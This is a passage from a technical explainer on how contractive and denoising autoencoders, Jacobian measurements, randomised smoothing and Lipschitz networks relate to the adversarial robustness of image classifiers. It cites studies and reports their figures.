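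A lower score means less sensitivity to the deformations. A single-layer CAE scored 8.23, two stacked CAEs scored 2.84 and a deep belief network scored 2.36. Contractive training had therefore not made the features especially insensitive to these deformations, which is expected if the deformations lie along the manifold. Rifai and colleagues then trained the second layer with an extra penalty on its response to the steps JJᵀε, which reduced the score to 1.95 although training had not used the deformations. On the face data, the same penalty lowered the expression classification error from 23.7% to 21.8%.

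### Contraction curves

Singular values describe only the immediate neighbourhood of x. To measure the contraction farther away, Rifai and colleagues used the contraction ratio

‖f(x₁) − f(x₀)‖ / ‖x₁ − x₀‖,

where x₀ is a validation example and x₁ is a random point at distance r from it. Averaging the ratio over many pairs with the same r gives one point of the contraction curve, and repeating this for larger r gives the rest. As r approaches zero, the ratio approaches the response that the Jacobian predicts for a random direction.

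How the ratio changes with distance matters more than its overall level. If the ratio were the same at every distance, the encoder would only be shrinking the whole input space, which a later layer could undo. Useful contraction is local, with a low ratio near the data and a higher one farther away.

On MNIST and CIFAR-bw, the CAE's contraction ratio rose with distance, peaked at about the largest distance between two training examples, and then fell. For all the other models except the DAE with Gaussian noise, the ratio fell from the start.

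Rifai and colleagues attribute the fall to saturation. Two sigmoid units with weight vectors of length 2 illustrate both shapes. At x₀, one outputs 0.99, like many units in a CAE, and the other outputs 0.5. The table gives the change in each unit's output divided by the step's length, for a step in the direction opposite its weight vector.

| Distance from x₀ | Unit with output 0.99 | Unit with output 0.5 |
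|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The first unit starts on a flat part of the sigmoid, crosses the steep part and reaches the other flat part. The second starts on the steep part and can only move to a flatter one. In both cases the output eventually stops changing while the distance keeps growing, so the ratio falls.

Rifai and colleagues found that stacking a second CAE on the first strengthened the effect. The curve became lower and flatter at short and medium distances, and its peak moved farther out.

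These curves describe typical random changes, which look like static when added to an image. They do not measure what happens when one digit gradually turns into another. A step along a unit's weights can also reach the steep part of its sigmoid much sooner than a random step.

### Where the Jacobian stops predicting the response

A contraction curve does not show the distance at which the derivatives become misleading. It also does not show the direction in which h moves, so an encoder could move h by the predicted distance in the wrong direction without changing the curve. *How Local Is Local Enough?* (Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues, 2026) introduced a measurement that covers both.

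For an input direction u of length 1 and a step size η, the actual response is Δ = f(x + ηu) − f(x), and the linear prediction is ηJu. Their first quantity is the size ratio,

R(η) = E‖Δ‖² / (η² E‖Ju‖²),

which averages over the directions u. It is 1 if the response has the predicted size and 4 if h moves twice as far as predicted in every direction. It is roughly the square of the contraction curve after dividing the curve by its starting value. The second quantity is the cosine of the angle between Δ and Ju, again averaged over u, which falls below 1 when h moves in a different direction from the predicted one.

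The departure scale is the smallest η at which either R or the average cosine leaves its tolerance. At a tolerance of 10%, this happens when R is below 0.9 or above 1.11, or when the average cosine is below 0.9. Because the departure scale relies on averages, the prediction can fail at a smaller η in individual directions.

Szymkowiak and colleagues give distances in gray levels, where one gray level is a root-mean-square change of one step on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. For a 224 × 224 colour image, which has 150,528 values, this is a Euclidean distance of about 1.52 when the values run from 0 to 1.

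They measured seven trained image encoders on 1,000 ImageNet images, one per class. For each image they used 17 step sizes from 0.0066 to 66 gray levels and 2,048 random directions, in opposite pairs u and −u so that an error proportional to η would cancel within each pair. On artificial encoders with known departure scales, the procedure was accurate to within 2%.

The encoders included convolutional networks and transformers. Three learned from labels, two from images alone and two from images with text. The table gives the median departure scale in gray levels. The last column is for the leading singular direction, where the Jacobian's response is largest.

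| Encoder | Training | Random directions, 10% tolerance | Random directions, 50% tolerance | Leading direction, 10% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Labels | 0.15 | 0.82 | 0.007 or less |
| ConvNeXt-T | Labels | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.027 |
| ViT-S/16 | Labels | 0.16 | 0.70 | 0.007 or less |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 0.31 | 1.23 | 0.035 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-T | Images alone | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.013 |
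| CLIP | Images and text | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.007 or less |
| SigLIP 2 | Images and text | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.007 or less |

These distances are very short. Rounding pixel values to whole numbers, as ordinary image files do, changes an image by about 0.29 gray levels, which is more than the median departure scale of every encoder except DINOv2. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1, a moderate setting for a DAE, changes it by 25.5 gray levels, and the common attack limit of 8/255 allows a change of up to eight.

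ConvNeXt-V2-T is the encoder in the group most like a DAE. It was trained as a masked autoencoder, which reconstructs hidden parts of an image, much as a DAE with masking noise does. But its departure scale is similar to those of the encoders trained with labels.

The result did not depend on fine-grained static. When Szymkowiak and colleagues restricted the random changes to particular spatial frequencies, from broad light and dark areas to fine detail, the median departure scale for the three label-trained encoders stayed between 0.07 and 0.40 gray levels. It also stayed below one gray level on generated images and on two sets of unusual photographs.

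### The response beyond the departure scale

As input changes along random directions grew, the encoders' representations first moved farther than predicted and then less far. The median size ratio peaked at changes of 0.66 to 3.7 gray levels, depending on the encoder, with peak values from 1.3 for ResNet-50 to 8.0 for CLIP. It fell back below 1 at 4 to 20 gray levels. The CAE's contraction curve rises and falls in the same way, but these encoders have no sigmoid hidden units and were trained without a contractive penalty. The shape alone is therefore not evidence of contractive training.

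The contraction ratio also falls with distance for another reason. In four of the encoders, Szymkowiak and colleagues tracked the output as the input moved away from the image in a straight line. On average, the output's speed stayed above its starting value even at the largest distances, but its direction kept turning, so later movements partly cancelled earlier ones. The output of a saturated unit stops moving instead. A low contraction ratio far from an example can therefore mean either that the encoder is insensitive there or that its output is moving quickly but staying close to where it started.

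Along the leading singular direction, the response fell short of the Jacobian's prediction from the start. The prediction was that the output would move roughly 130 to 220 times as far as in a random direction. For a change of about one gray level, the squared response was at most 3.2% of the predicted value, and for CLIP it was 0.06%. CLIP's output therefore moved about 2.4% of the predicted distance, which removes most of the leading direction's predicted advantage over a random one. The direction with the largest derivative is not necessarily the most damaging for a change of visible size.

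The Jacobian is also unreliable for identifying the directions that an encoder ignores. ResNet-50 turns the 150,528 values of an image into 2,048 outputs, so the directions in which the linear prediction is exactly zero form a subspace with at least 98.6% of the input dimensions. Szymkowiak and colleagues moved images along random directions in this subspace. For most images, a change of about one gray level was enough for the response to reach the level predicted for an ordinary random direction. An encoder can therefore have a zero derivative in a direction and still respond to a barely visible change along it.

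Methods that rely on derivatives are affected too. DeepFool, an attack on classifiers, calculates where the nearest class boundary would be if the classifier were linear, and steps just past it. If the linear prediction held, the first step would always change the label. In tests on four ImageNet classifiers, it did so for only 8.5% to 39.4% of the images. The median first step was 0.06 to 0.13 gray levels long, but for most images the step was already longer than the departure scale in that direction. DeepFool can still succeed because it recalculates the derivatives after every step.

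### How training changes the departure scale

The short range comes largely from training. The median departure scale fell from 13.2 gray levels with random weights to 0.12 after training for ConvNeXt-T, and from 6.9 to 0.16 for ViT-S/16. ResNet-50 changed less, from 0.26 to 0.15. When Szymkowiak and colleagues measured another ConvNeXt-T as they trained it, most of the decline came in the first of 128 passes through the data.

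What the network learns also matters. On CIFAR-10, a network trained on the true labels moved farther than predicted at intermediate distances for 85% of test images. An identical network that memorised randomly shuffled labels did so for none, and its departure scale was 2.5 times as long. But fine-tuning the ImageNet encoders on shuffled labels did not remove the effect, so the effect may depend on what a network learned earlier.

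Adversarial training is the most relevant comparison for a contractive penalty, because it strongly reduces the derivatives. Szymkowiak and colleagues measured a series of ResNet-50 networks trained against ℓ2 attacks of increasing size. From the ordinary network to the one trained against the largest attacks, the mean squared linear response to random directions fell by a factor of about 1,700, while the median departure scale stayed between 0.20 and 0.23 gray levels.

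The largest attacks in that series had an ℓ2 norm of 5, or about 3.3 gray levels, so the network was trained against changes up to about 15 times as long as its departure scale. Its size ratio peaked at 37 gray levels, where its squared response was 658 times what its own Jacobian predicted. Dividing 658 by 1,700 shows that, per unit of distance, the squared response at the peak was roughly 40% of the ordinary network's linear prediction. At that distance, training had therefore reduced sensitivity far less than the derivatives suggest.

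Training against ℓ∞ attacks usually lengthened the departure scale. For ResNet-50, it rose from 0.23 gray levels to 0.46 with attacks of up to 1/255 and to 0.38 with attacks of up to 4/255, but fell to 0.09 with attacks of up to 8/255. With attacks of up to 4/255, it roughly tripled for both ConvNeXt-T (0.13 to 0.42) and ViT-S/16 (0.23 to 0.77). All these values are below one gray level.

The departure scale gives the distance over which the Jacobian can replace a direct measurement. A short departure scale does not imply that the network is fragile, because the tolerance is relative to the linear prediction. If that prediction is tiny, the response can exceed it many times over and still be small.

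### What this means for penalties at the data points

If a CAE's departure scale were as short as those of the image encoders, a small penalty at the training examples would guarantee a small response only to changes of a fraction of a gray level. Any insensitivity to larger changes would have to come from something else, such as the shape of the activation function or the smoothness of the whole network.

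Reducing the derivative need not extend the range over which it is accurate, even for a single sigmoid unit. On the flat part of the sigmoid, the gap between the output and its limit grows or shrinks exponentially as the input moves along the weight vector. The departure scale in that direction, at a 10% tolerance, is therefore about 0.43/‖W_j‖, however small the derivative is. The unit with an output of 0.99 and a weight vector of length 2 has a departure scale of 0.22, in the same units as the input. Doubling its weights and offset reduces its contractive penalty by a factor of more than 2,000, as calculated earlier, but halves its departure scale to 0.11.

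Szymkowiak and colleagues did not measure any CAEs. The original CAEs had one or two sigmoid layers and were trained on far smaller images, so their departure scales could be much longer than those of the deep networks in the table. The higher-order version by Rifai and colleagues, which also penalises changes in the Jacobian, should have a longer departure scale than the first-order CAE. Measuring both versions would show whether it does.

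In practice, a designer can measure the encoder's response at the size of change that matters. For example, one can change inputs by eight gray levels and compare how far h moves with the typical distance between the representations of different examples. This requires only forward passes through the encoder. The Jacobian is still useful for finding candidate directions, as it was for the tangents.

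### Sparse features

The gap between small derivatives and stable features also matters for sparse autoencoders. Rifai and colleagues expected these to be highly contractive, because a sigmoid is almost flat where its output is close to zero. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) found that the features of sparse autoencoders used to interpret language models are fragile under small changes to the input.

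This shows that sparsity is not enough to make features stable, though it does not refute the original argument, which concerned the derivatives of sigmoid units. A rectified linear unit just below its threshold has an output and a derivative of zero, yet a small change in its input can switch it on. The language model, which comes before the autoencoder, can also turn a small change in the text into a large change in the autoencoder's input activations.

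## From average noise to worst-case changes

A DAE's loss averages over random corruption, and a CAE's penalty averages over all input directions. But an attacker needs only one direction that changes a classifier's answer. Because images have hundreds or thousands of input values, the worst direction can be far more damaging than a typical one.

### The √d gap

A linear classifier chooses between two classes by the sign of a score, s(x) = w·x + b, where x has d components. Gaussian noise ε with standard deviation σ per component changes the score by w·ε, which has mean 0 and standard deviation σ‖w‖. The length of the noise vector is about σ√d. An attacker who moves x a distance ρ along w changes the score by ρ‖w‖, so a move of length σ, about 1/√d the length of the noise, changes the score as much as the noise typically does.

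For MNIST's 784 pixels, √d is 28, so a chosen change of length 0.1 shifts the score as much as noise of length 2.8. The ratio is about 55 for CIFAR-10 images and 388 for 224 × 224 colour images. It grows with d because noise spreads its length evenly over d perpendicular directions, and only one of them changes the score.

The Frobenius and spectral norms of a Jacobian J differ in the same way. A random step of length 1 in n input dimensions produces a root-mean-square change of ‖J‖_F/√n in the output, while the worst-case step of that length produces a change equal to the spectral norm. The two encoders from the previous section have the same contractive penalty, but one has a singular value of 3 and 99 of 0.1, while the other has 100 of 0.316. With 784 inputs, a random unit step moves h by about 0.11 in both, but the worst-case step moves h by 3 in the first and 0.316 in the second.

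The spectral norm can't exceed the Frobenius norm, so a small enough penalty would also limit the response in the worst direction at that point. In practice, the need to reconstruct the input works against making the penalty that small. In the earlier linear example, the CAE kept 97% of a movement along the direction in which the data varied most. The penalty can remove many weak responses while leaving the strongest one, which an attacker would use, almost unchanged.

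### Tests on nonlinear networks

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) derived a formal relation between linear classifiers' robustness to random noise and to adversaries. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extended the result to nonlinear classifiers and to attackers with a limited choice of direction. Such an attacker can change the input only within a randomly drawn m-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space, but picks the best change within it. For a linear classifier, the shortest change that succeeds is about √(d/m) times as long as it would be without that restriction, because projecting the weight vector w onto a random subspace keeps, on average, m/d of its squared length.

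An attacker restricted to 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a change only ten times as long as the shortest one that works without the restriction. For nonlinear classifiers, the theorem gives the same scaling up to constant factors, provided that the boundary between two classes curves only slightly. Fawzi and colleagues tested the prediction on four convolutional networks, with 1,000 images for each. With 1% of the dimensions, the average ratio was 4% to 10% above the predicted value of 10. They also built a subspace from pictures of a few words in different sizes and positions, and found a combination of these pictures that changed the predicted label without visibly changing the photograph. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) derives similar results for other kinds of random noise.

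These nearly flat boundaries are compatible with the short departure scales in the previous section. For example, sigmoid(w·x) is a strongly curved function of x, but the inputs where it equals 0.5 form a hyperplane. A linear approximation can therefore mispredict how fast the output changes even when the boundary is nearly flat.

If the boundary is flat, the error rate in noise also determines the distance to the nearest error. Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. If a linear classifier misclassifies a share μ of the noisy copies of x, with μ below one half, the distance from x to the boundary is −σΦ⁻¹(μ). *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) gives a CIFAR-10 example with an error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1. The noisy copies are about 5.54 away from the original, but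 the nearest error is 0.23 away.

Ford and colleagues compared the distances this formula predicts with the distances to the nearest errors that projected gradient descent found for several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For most images, the distance found was close to the linear prediction. For one ImageNet photograph, 0.1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.08 received a particular wrong label. The formula predicted that the nearest error with that label was at distance 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. An attack that accepted any wrong label succeeded at 0.024, so a low rate of one wrong label under noise is weak evidence about how close other errors are.

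The formula also shows why a low average loss under weak noise is poor evidence of robustness. If a linear classifier's decision boundary is 0.5 away from an input, noise with σ = 0.1 causes an error in about one in 3.5 million noisy copies. Training would almost never sample such an error, so it could hardly correct one. At σ = 0.5, the same boundary causes errors in 16% of noisy copies, so training would sample them often.

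Ford and colleagues found that training a classifier on noisy images moderately improved its robustness to attacks, though adversarial training improved it more. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 with noise of σ = 0.15 reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images, so its robustness to noise did not fully carry over to new images, even with the same noise.

### Smoothing without labels

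Unlike the classifiers in those tests, a DAE or CAE usually trains without labels, so its objective can't determine where the class boundaries lie or keep them far from the data.

In the linear example, the DAE kept only 4% of a movement in the direction with variance 0.01. Suppose the class depends only on whether the coordinate in that direction is positive. A classifier applied to the reconstruction can still use the sign of that coordinate, so its boundary in the input space stays where it was. An example is typically 0.1 from this boundary with or without the DAE, so shrinking the response didn't make the attacker's task any harder.

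Smoothing can improve the position of a boundary when the data have a gap between the classes. In the earlier threshold example, a DAE moved the steep part of the function to the middle of such a gap because its noise reached that far. But this depends on the gap coinciding with the class boundary.

### Changes on and off the manifold

Autoencoders contract most strongly in directions that leave the data manifold, and many ordinary attacks move inputs in those directions. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested whether attacks leave the manifold, using a synthetic data set whose manifold they knew. They generated images of the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts, with random shifts, rotations, slants and changes of size. For each adversarial example, they then searched for the closest image that the same process could generate from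 the same letter and font.

The closest image was almost always the original test image, so the attack had left the manifold at nearly a right angle. Handwritten characters gave a similar result, although Stutz and colleagues could only approximate their manifold, using each image's 50 nearest neighbours. This is the best case for a contractive encoder, because its training discourages sensitivity to changes in these directions. Its response must still stay small over the whole length of the attack, and the classifier must not amplify any remaining response.

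Contraction across the manifold does not protect against changes along it. Stutz and colleagues searched for such changes by altering the variables that generate an image instead of its pixels. For the synthetic letters, these variables were properties such as position and rotation. For real images, they trained a separate generative model on each class so that the attack would not change the true class. The successful changes were recognisable, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8. These adversarial examples were harder to find than ordinary ones, but they existed in all four data sets.

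Reconstruction forces an encoder to preserve such changes, so the classifier must learn from labels that they don't matter. As Stutz and colleagues added labelled training images, the success rate of attacks along the manifold fell closely with the test error in most of these data sets. The success rate of ordinary attacks hardly changed, except in networks with adversarial training. Better generalisation and contraction perpendicular to the manifold therefore address different errors, and an attacker who can change pixels freely can exploit both kinds.

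### Randomised smoothing

Random noise can still give a proof of robustness to worst-case changes if it is also added at test time. In 2018, *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* introduced the first such method to work on ImageNet-sized networks. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter derived the largest guarantee that Gaussian noise allows.

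The method starts from any classifier F, called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier G returns the class that F chooses most often for noisy copies of x:

G(x) = the class c with the highest probability P(F(x + ε) = c), where ε has standard deviation σ in each component.

Suppose F chooses class A with probability at least p_A, and every other class with probability at most p_B, where p_A > p_B. The theorem states that G still returns A after any change δ with an ℓ2 norm below

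R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

This distance R is the certified radius. With two classes, p_B is 1 − p_A, so the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The theorem holds whatever the structure of F, so F can be a neural network of any size.

The proof for two classes uses the worst base classifier F for a given change δ, among those that choose A for a share p of the noisy copies of x. Moving x to x + δ shifts the centre of the noise, so points on the far side become more likely and points on the near side less likely. The worst F chooses A at the points that lose the most probability and the other class at those that gain the most. Its boundary is a plane perpendicular to δ, at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x.

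After the change, the centre of the noise is closer to this plane by ‖δ‖, so the share of votes for A falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ). This stays above one half if ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). Any other F with the same p would lose no more votes, so the guarantee holds for all of them. No larger distance can be guaranteed from the vote alone, because with the worst-case F, A loses its majority just beyond this one.

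With σ = 0.5 and a 90% vote for A, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and the certified radius is 0.64. The noise on a CIFAR-10 image at this setting has a length of about 28, or 43 times the radius, so the √d gap remains. The radius is comparable to the noise's standard deviation along a single direction, because only the noise along that direction matters for a change in it.

The certified radius has the same formula as the distance to a linear classifier's boundary. A flat boundary of F is the worst case for the smoothed classifier G. But Ford and colleagues use a geometric theorem to show that, for F itself, no other boundary with the same error rate in noise keeps a typical noisy image farther from the nearest error. The certificate applies only to G, so F on its own may still fail after a tiny change.

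### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute a neural network's voting probabilities exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them from many noisy copies of the input and use a lower confidence bound for p_A. The certificate then has a small, chosen probability of being wrong.

Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the lower bound at 99.9% confidence is about 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. With 10,000 copies, the limit is about 3.2σ. Certifying a larger radius usually requires more noise, which makes the images harder to classify.

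Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least a stated size. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues achieved 49% at radius 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. Unlike robust accuracy, these figures can't fall when someone invents a stronger attack. But the radii are small compared with the common ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, which allows an ℓ2 change of up to about 12 on a 224 × 224 colour image. A radius of 1.0 covers a change of about 8 brightness steps in each of 1,000 pixel values, or 80 steps in each of ten.

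### Putting a denoiser in front

An ordinary classifier works poorly as F because it was not trained on noisy images, so its votes are spread across classes. Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifiers on noisy images. Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, instead left the classifier as it was and placed a denoiser in front of it. The theorem applies unchanged when F is the denoiser followed by the classifier.

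In this role, a denoiser has to remove only the Gaussian noise the defender adds. It doesn't need to recognise or undo the attacker's change, as it would if it cleaned each input once, with no added noise or voting. A poor denoiser makes the votes less consistent and the certified radius smaller, but the proof still holds.

Adding a denoiser raised an ordinary ImageNet classifier's certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 4% to 33%. Salman and colleagues trained a separate denoiser for each noise level and compared two objectives. The first was the DAE's loss, the squared distance to the clean image. The second trained the denoiser so that the classifier would give the denoised image the same label as the clean one. The second objective gave higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, which suggests that the DAE's loss trains the denoiser to restore details that don't affect the class.

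If only the classifier's predictions are available, one can train the denoiser against other classifiers. This gave 31% at radius 0.5 on ImageNet, almost as much as training it against the classifier itself.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the special-purpose denoiser with an existing diffusion model. A diffusion model scales an image by √α and adds noise with variance 1 − α, where α depends on the time step. Relative to the image, the noise therefore has variance (1 − α)/α. To smooth with a given σ, they find the time step at which this variance equals σ², scale the noisy image by √α, and denoise it once. An ordinary classifier then labels the result.

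The table shows how σ affected their certified accuracy on ImageNet, in per cent. A radius of 0 means accuracy without an attack.

| Noise σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8 | 71.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 77.1 | 67.8 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 | 35.5 | 29.5 | 13.1 |

The zeros follow from the sampling limit, because with 10,000 copies and σ = 0.25 no radius can exceed about 0.8. An earlier method with classifiers trained specifically for smoothing reached 23.4% at radius 3.0. Carlini and colleagues suggest that when the noise is very strong, diffusion models generate content that was not in the original, sometimes including features of the wrong class.

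Their experiments also help in choosing the training noise for a DAE. On CIFAR-10, they added noise at σ = 0.5 and measured an ordinary classifier's accuracy on the denoised images. A denoiser trained only at σ = 0.5 gave 60.1%, one trained at three levels gave 68.1%, and one trained on the full range gave 72.3%. A denoiser trained only at σ = 0.25 gave 16.2%. Training on a range of noise levels helped even when the test used a single known level.

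Denoising in one step also worked better than a diffusion model's usual gradual process. One step returns roughly the posterior mean, which is blurry but faithful to the original, while the gradual process adds fresh noise at each step and fills in sharp details that may be wrong. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) also found that extra denoising steps increased the variance and lowered accuracy on unaltered ImageNet images. The fresh noise seems to be the problem, because Carlini and colleagues found that a multi-step method without it did better than a single step, raising one classifier's accuracy at σ = 0.5 from 64.0% to 73.0%.

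### Certified accuracy since 2025

A denoised image differs from the clean images the classifier was trained on. Carlini and colleagues had earlier raised one CIFAR-10 classifier's certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 55.7% to 63.8% by fine-tuning it on denoised images. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) uses training designed specifically to counter this mismatch and reports the highest ImageNet figures in the table below (in per cent).

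| Method | Base classifier | Radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | Trained on noisy images | 49 | 37 | 29 |
| Salman and colleagues | Ordinary, with a special-purpose denoiser | 33 | 14 | 6 |
| Carlini and colleagues | Ordinary, with a diffusion model | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 |
| *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* | Diffusion model, trained against the mismatch | 74 | 64 | 56 |

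The improvement since 2019 comes partly from larger classifiers and more training data, so the table does not isolate the effect of the denoiser.

Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, address the trade-off in σ by choosing a noise level for each input. Because an attacker could change the input so that the system picks a different σ, Sun et al. also smooth the model that chooses σ and certify a radius within which its choice stays the same. The final certified radius is the smaller of this radius and the classifier's own. Compared with earlier methods that adapt the noise, this raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1.0 by a relative 17.1%. The method adds about 60% to the computation at test time.

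The main practical drawback is still computation time. The CIFAR-10 system of Carlini and colleagues processes 825 images a second on one GPU, so certifying one image with 100,000 noisy copies takes about two minutes. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) makes certification nearly ten times faster by passing the noise through a locally linearised model, which reduces the number of samples needed.

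### Bounding the derivative throughout a region

A bound on the derivatives can also give a certificate, but only if it holds at every point the attacker can reach. The change in a function along a straight line is the sum of its small changes, so if the spectral norm of the Jacobian is at most K everywhere between x and x + δ, the output moves by at most K‖δ‖. A function is K-Lipschitz if its output changes by at most K times the distance between any two inputs, and the smallest such K is its Lipschitz constant.

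For a classifier that uses the sign of a score s(x), the certified radius is |s(x)|/K, since no shorter change can bring the score to zero. With several classes, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) uses the margin, which is the highest class score minus the second highest. If the vector of scores is K-Lipschitz in the ℓ2 norm, the difference between two scores changes by at most √2 K times the distance the input moves, so the certified radius is the margin divided by √2 K. A margin of 0.7 with K = 1 gives a radius of about 0.49.

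The unit sigmoid(50(x − 0.2)) from an earlier section shows why the derivative at a data point is not enough. Suppose a classifier changes its answer when this output passes 0.5. At x = 0, the slope is about 0.002. Using that slope as K gives a radius of about 220, but the boundary is only 0.2 away. The largest slope anywhere is 12.5, and using that instead gives a valid but cautious radius of 0.04. Applying the same rule before the sigmoid, where the score is −10 and the slope is 50 everywhere, gives exactly 0.2.

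Even a very small CAE penalty provides no such K, because it is computed only at the training points. Penalties on a classifier's derivatives at the data have the same limitation. Randomised smoothing provides a bound that holds everywhere. Cohen and colleagues note that, for any base classifier, Φ⁻¹ of the smoothed probability of each class is (1/σ)-Lipschitz, and that their theorem follows from this.

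The usual way to obtain K for a deep network is to multiply the Lipschitz constants of its layers. The product is always a valid bound but can be far too large. If one layer multiplies two coordinates by 3 and 0.1, and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 3, the product of the constants is 9. But together the layers multiply both coordinates by 0.3, so the bound is 30 times too large and the certified radius 30 times too small.

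Many Lipschitz networks avoid this with orthogonal weight matrices, whose singular values are all 1. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) combines such matrices with operations that shift parts of an image and an activation function that takes the absolute value of some units. None of these steps can increase the distance between two inputs, so K is at most 1. A CAE aims instead for a few large singular values and many small ones. The matrices in LipNeXt preserve distances in every direction, and training makes the network robust by increasing the margin between the class scores.

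The resulting certificate is certain and, as *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains, needs only one pass through the network. LipNeXt, which has up to two billion parameters, improved on earlier Lipschitz networks on ImageNet, with certified accuracies of 41.2% at radius 36/255 (about 0.14) and 22.4% at radius 1.0. The version trained for the larger radius labels only 41.0% of unaltered images correctly. On CIFAR-10, the largest model, trained with extra generated images, reached 55.8% certified accuracy at radius 108/255 (about 0.42) and 92.7% accuracy on unaltered images.

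*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the two leading approaches to certified ℓ2 robustness. At radius 1.0 on ImageNet, smoothing reaches 64% and Lipschitz networks reach 22.4%, but smoothing needs thousands of passes and its guarantee is statistical.

### Denoisers that are contractive by construction

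A denoiser can have a built-in Lipschitz bound too. Shukla and Nair (2026), in *Provably Contractive and High-Quality Denoisers for Convergent Restoration*, designed one as a stack of 30 layers, each of which has three steps:

1. Replace the current image x by (1 − α)x + αy, where y is the noisy image and α is between 0 and 1.
2. Split the result into coarse and fine detail with a wavelet transform, and shrink the fine detail towards zero.
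3. Apply a convolution whose spectral norm is at most 1, then divide by (1 − α) + ε, where ε is a small positive number.

With y fixed, the first step multiplies the distance between two images by 1 − α, and the second can't increase it. The third can increase the distance by at most a factor of 1/((1 − α) + ε), which is not enough to cancel the first. Each layer therefore has a Lipschitz constant below 1, and so does the whole stack. The proof requires the convolution's exact norm, so Shukla and Nair calculate it with a Fourier transform instead of using the common approximation.

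Their stated guarantee is that an input change shorter than a given length moves the output by no more than that length. However, the proof for each layer treats y as fixed. It does not cover a change that also alters y, because that change enters every layer again through the term αy.

The main benefit is in image restoration, such as deblurring. Plug-and-play methods alternate between matching the measured image and applying a denoiser. This process may never converge with an unconstrained denoiser, but it can be proved to converge with a contractive one. Shukla and Nair also show examples in which mild JPEG compression noticeably degrades the output of a strong unconstrained denoiser but not of theirs.

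The constraint reduces denoising quality somewhat. Their network clearly improves on earlier denoisers with similar guarantees, but it still performs worse than the best unconstrained ones, although the gap is smaller than before.

The example with data at only +1 and −1 suggests why a gap is hard to avoid. If r has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and reproduces both points, then r(x) must equal x everywhere between them. An input of 0.8 stays at 0.8, while the best denoiser at σ = 0.5 moves it to 0.997. If the constant is below 1, r can't reproduce both points. The best denoiser has a slope of 4 midway between the points, which neither bound allows. A contractive denoiser can still remove noise at right angles to the line between two data points, but it can't move inputs on either side of the midpoint further apart, toward their nearest data points.

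A contractive denoiser on its own also does little for a classifier. If the denoiser has a Lipschitz constant L and the classifier has a certified radius ρ at the denoised image, the combined system has a certified radius of at least ρ/L, which is about 5% larger than ρ when L = 0.95. An ordinary classifier has no useful ρ, so the guarantee has to come from a classifier that has one or from a vote over noisy copies.

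## Denoising the input of a classifier

The simplest way to use a DAE as a defence is to clean every image with it before classification and leave the classifier unchanged. This is now called purification. Gu and Rigazio (2014) made the first direct test of it, on MNIST digits, in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*.

They trained four classifiers and used the method of Szegedy and colleagues to build adversarial examples against each one, with changes just large enough to fool the classifier on at least 99% of the images. Lightly blurring these images still left error rates of 44–68%. A DAE trained only on digits with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.1 reduced the error to 5–12%. Training it with σ = 0.5 instead gave a higher error of 10–16%.

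Gu and Rigazio also trained a plain autoencoder to turn adversarial examples back into the original digits and to copy unaltered digits. The table gives the percentage of test digits misclassified.

| Classifier | Unaltered digits | Adversarial examples | After the DAE (σ = 0.1) | After the autoencoder trained on attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 100 units | 1.77 | 99.9 | 5.0 | 2.3 |
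| Two layers of 200 units | 1.65 | 99.9 | 4.9 | 2.2 |
| Autoencoder-based | 2.0 | 99.6 | 11.5 | 2.7 |
| Convolutional | 0.90 | 100 | 9.1 | 2.6 |

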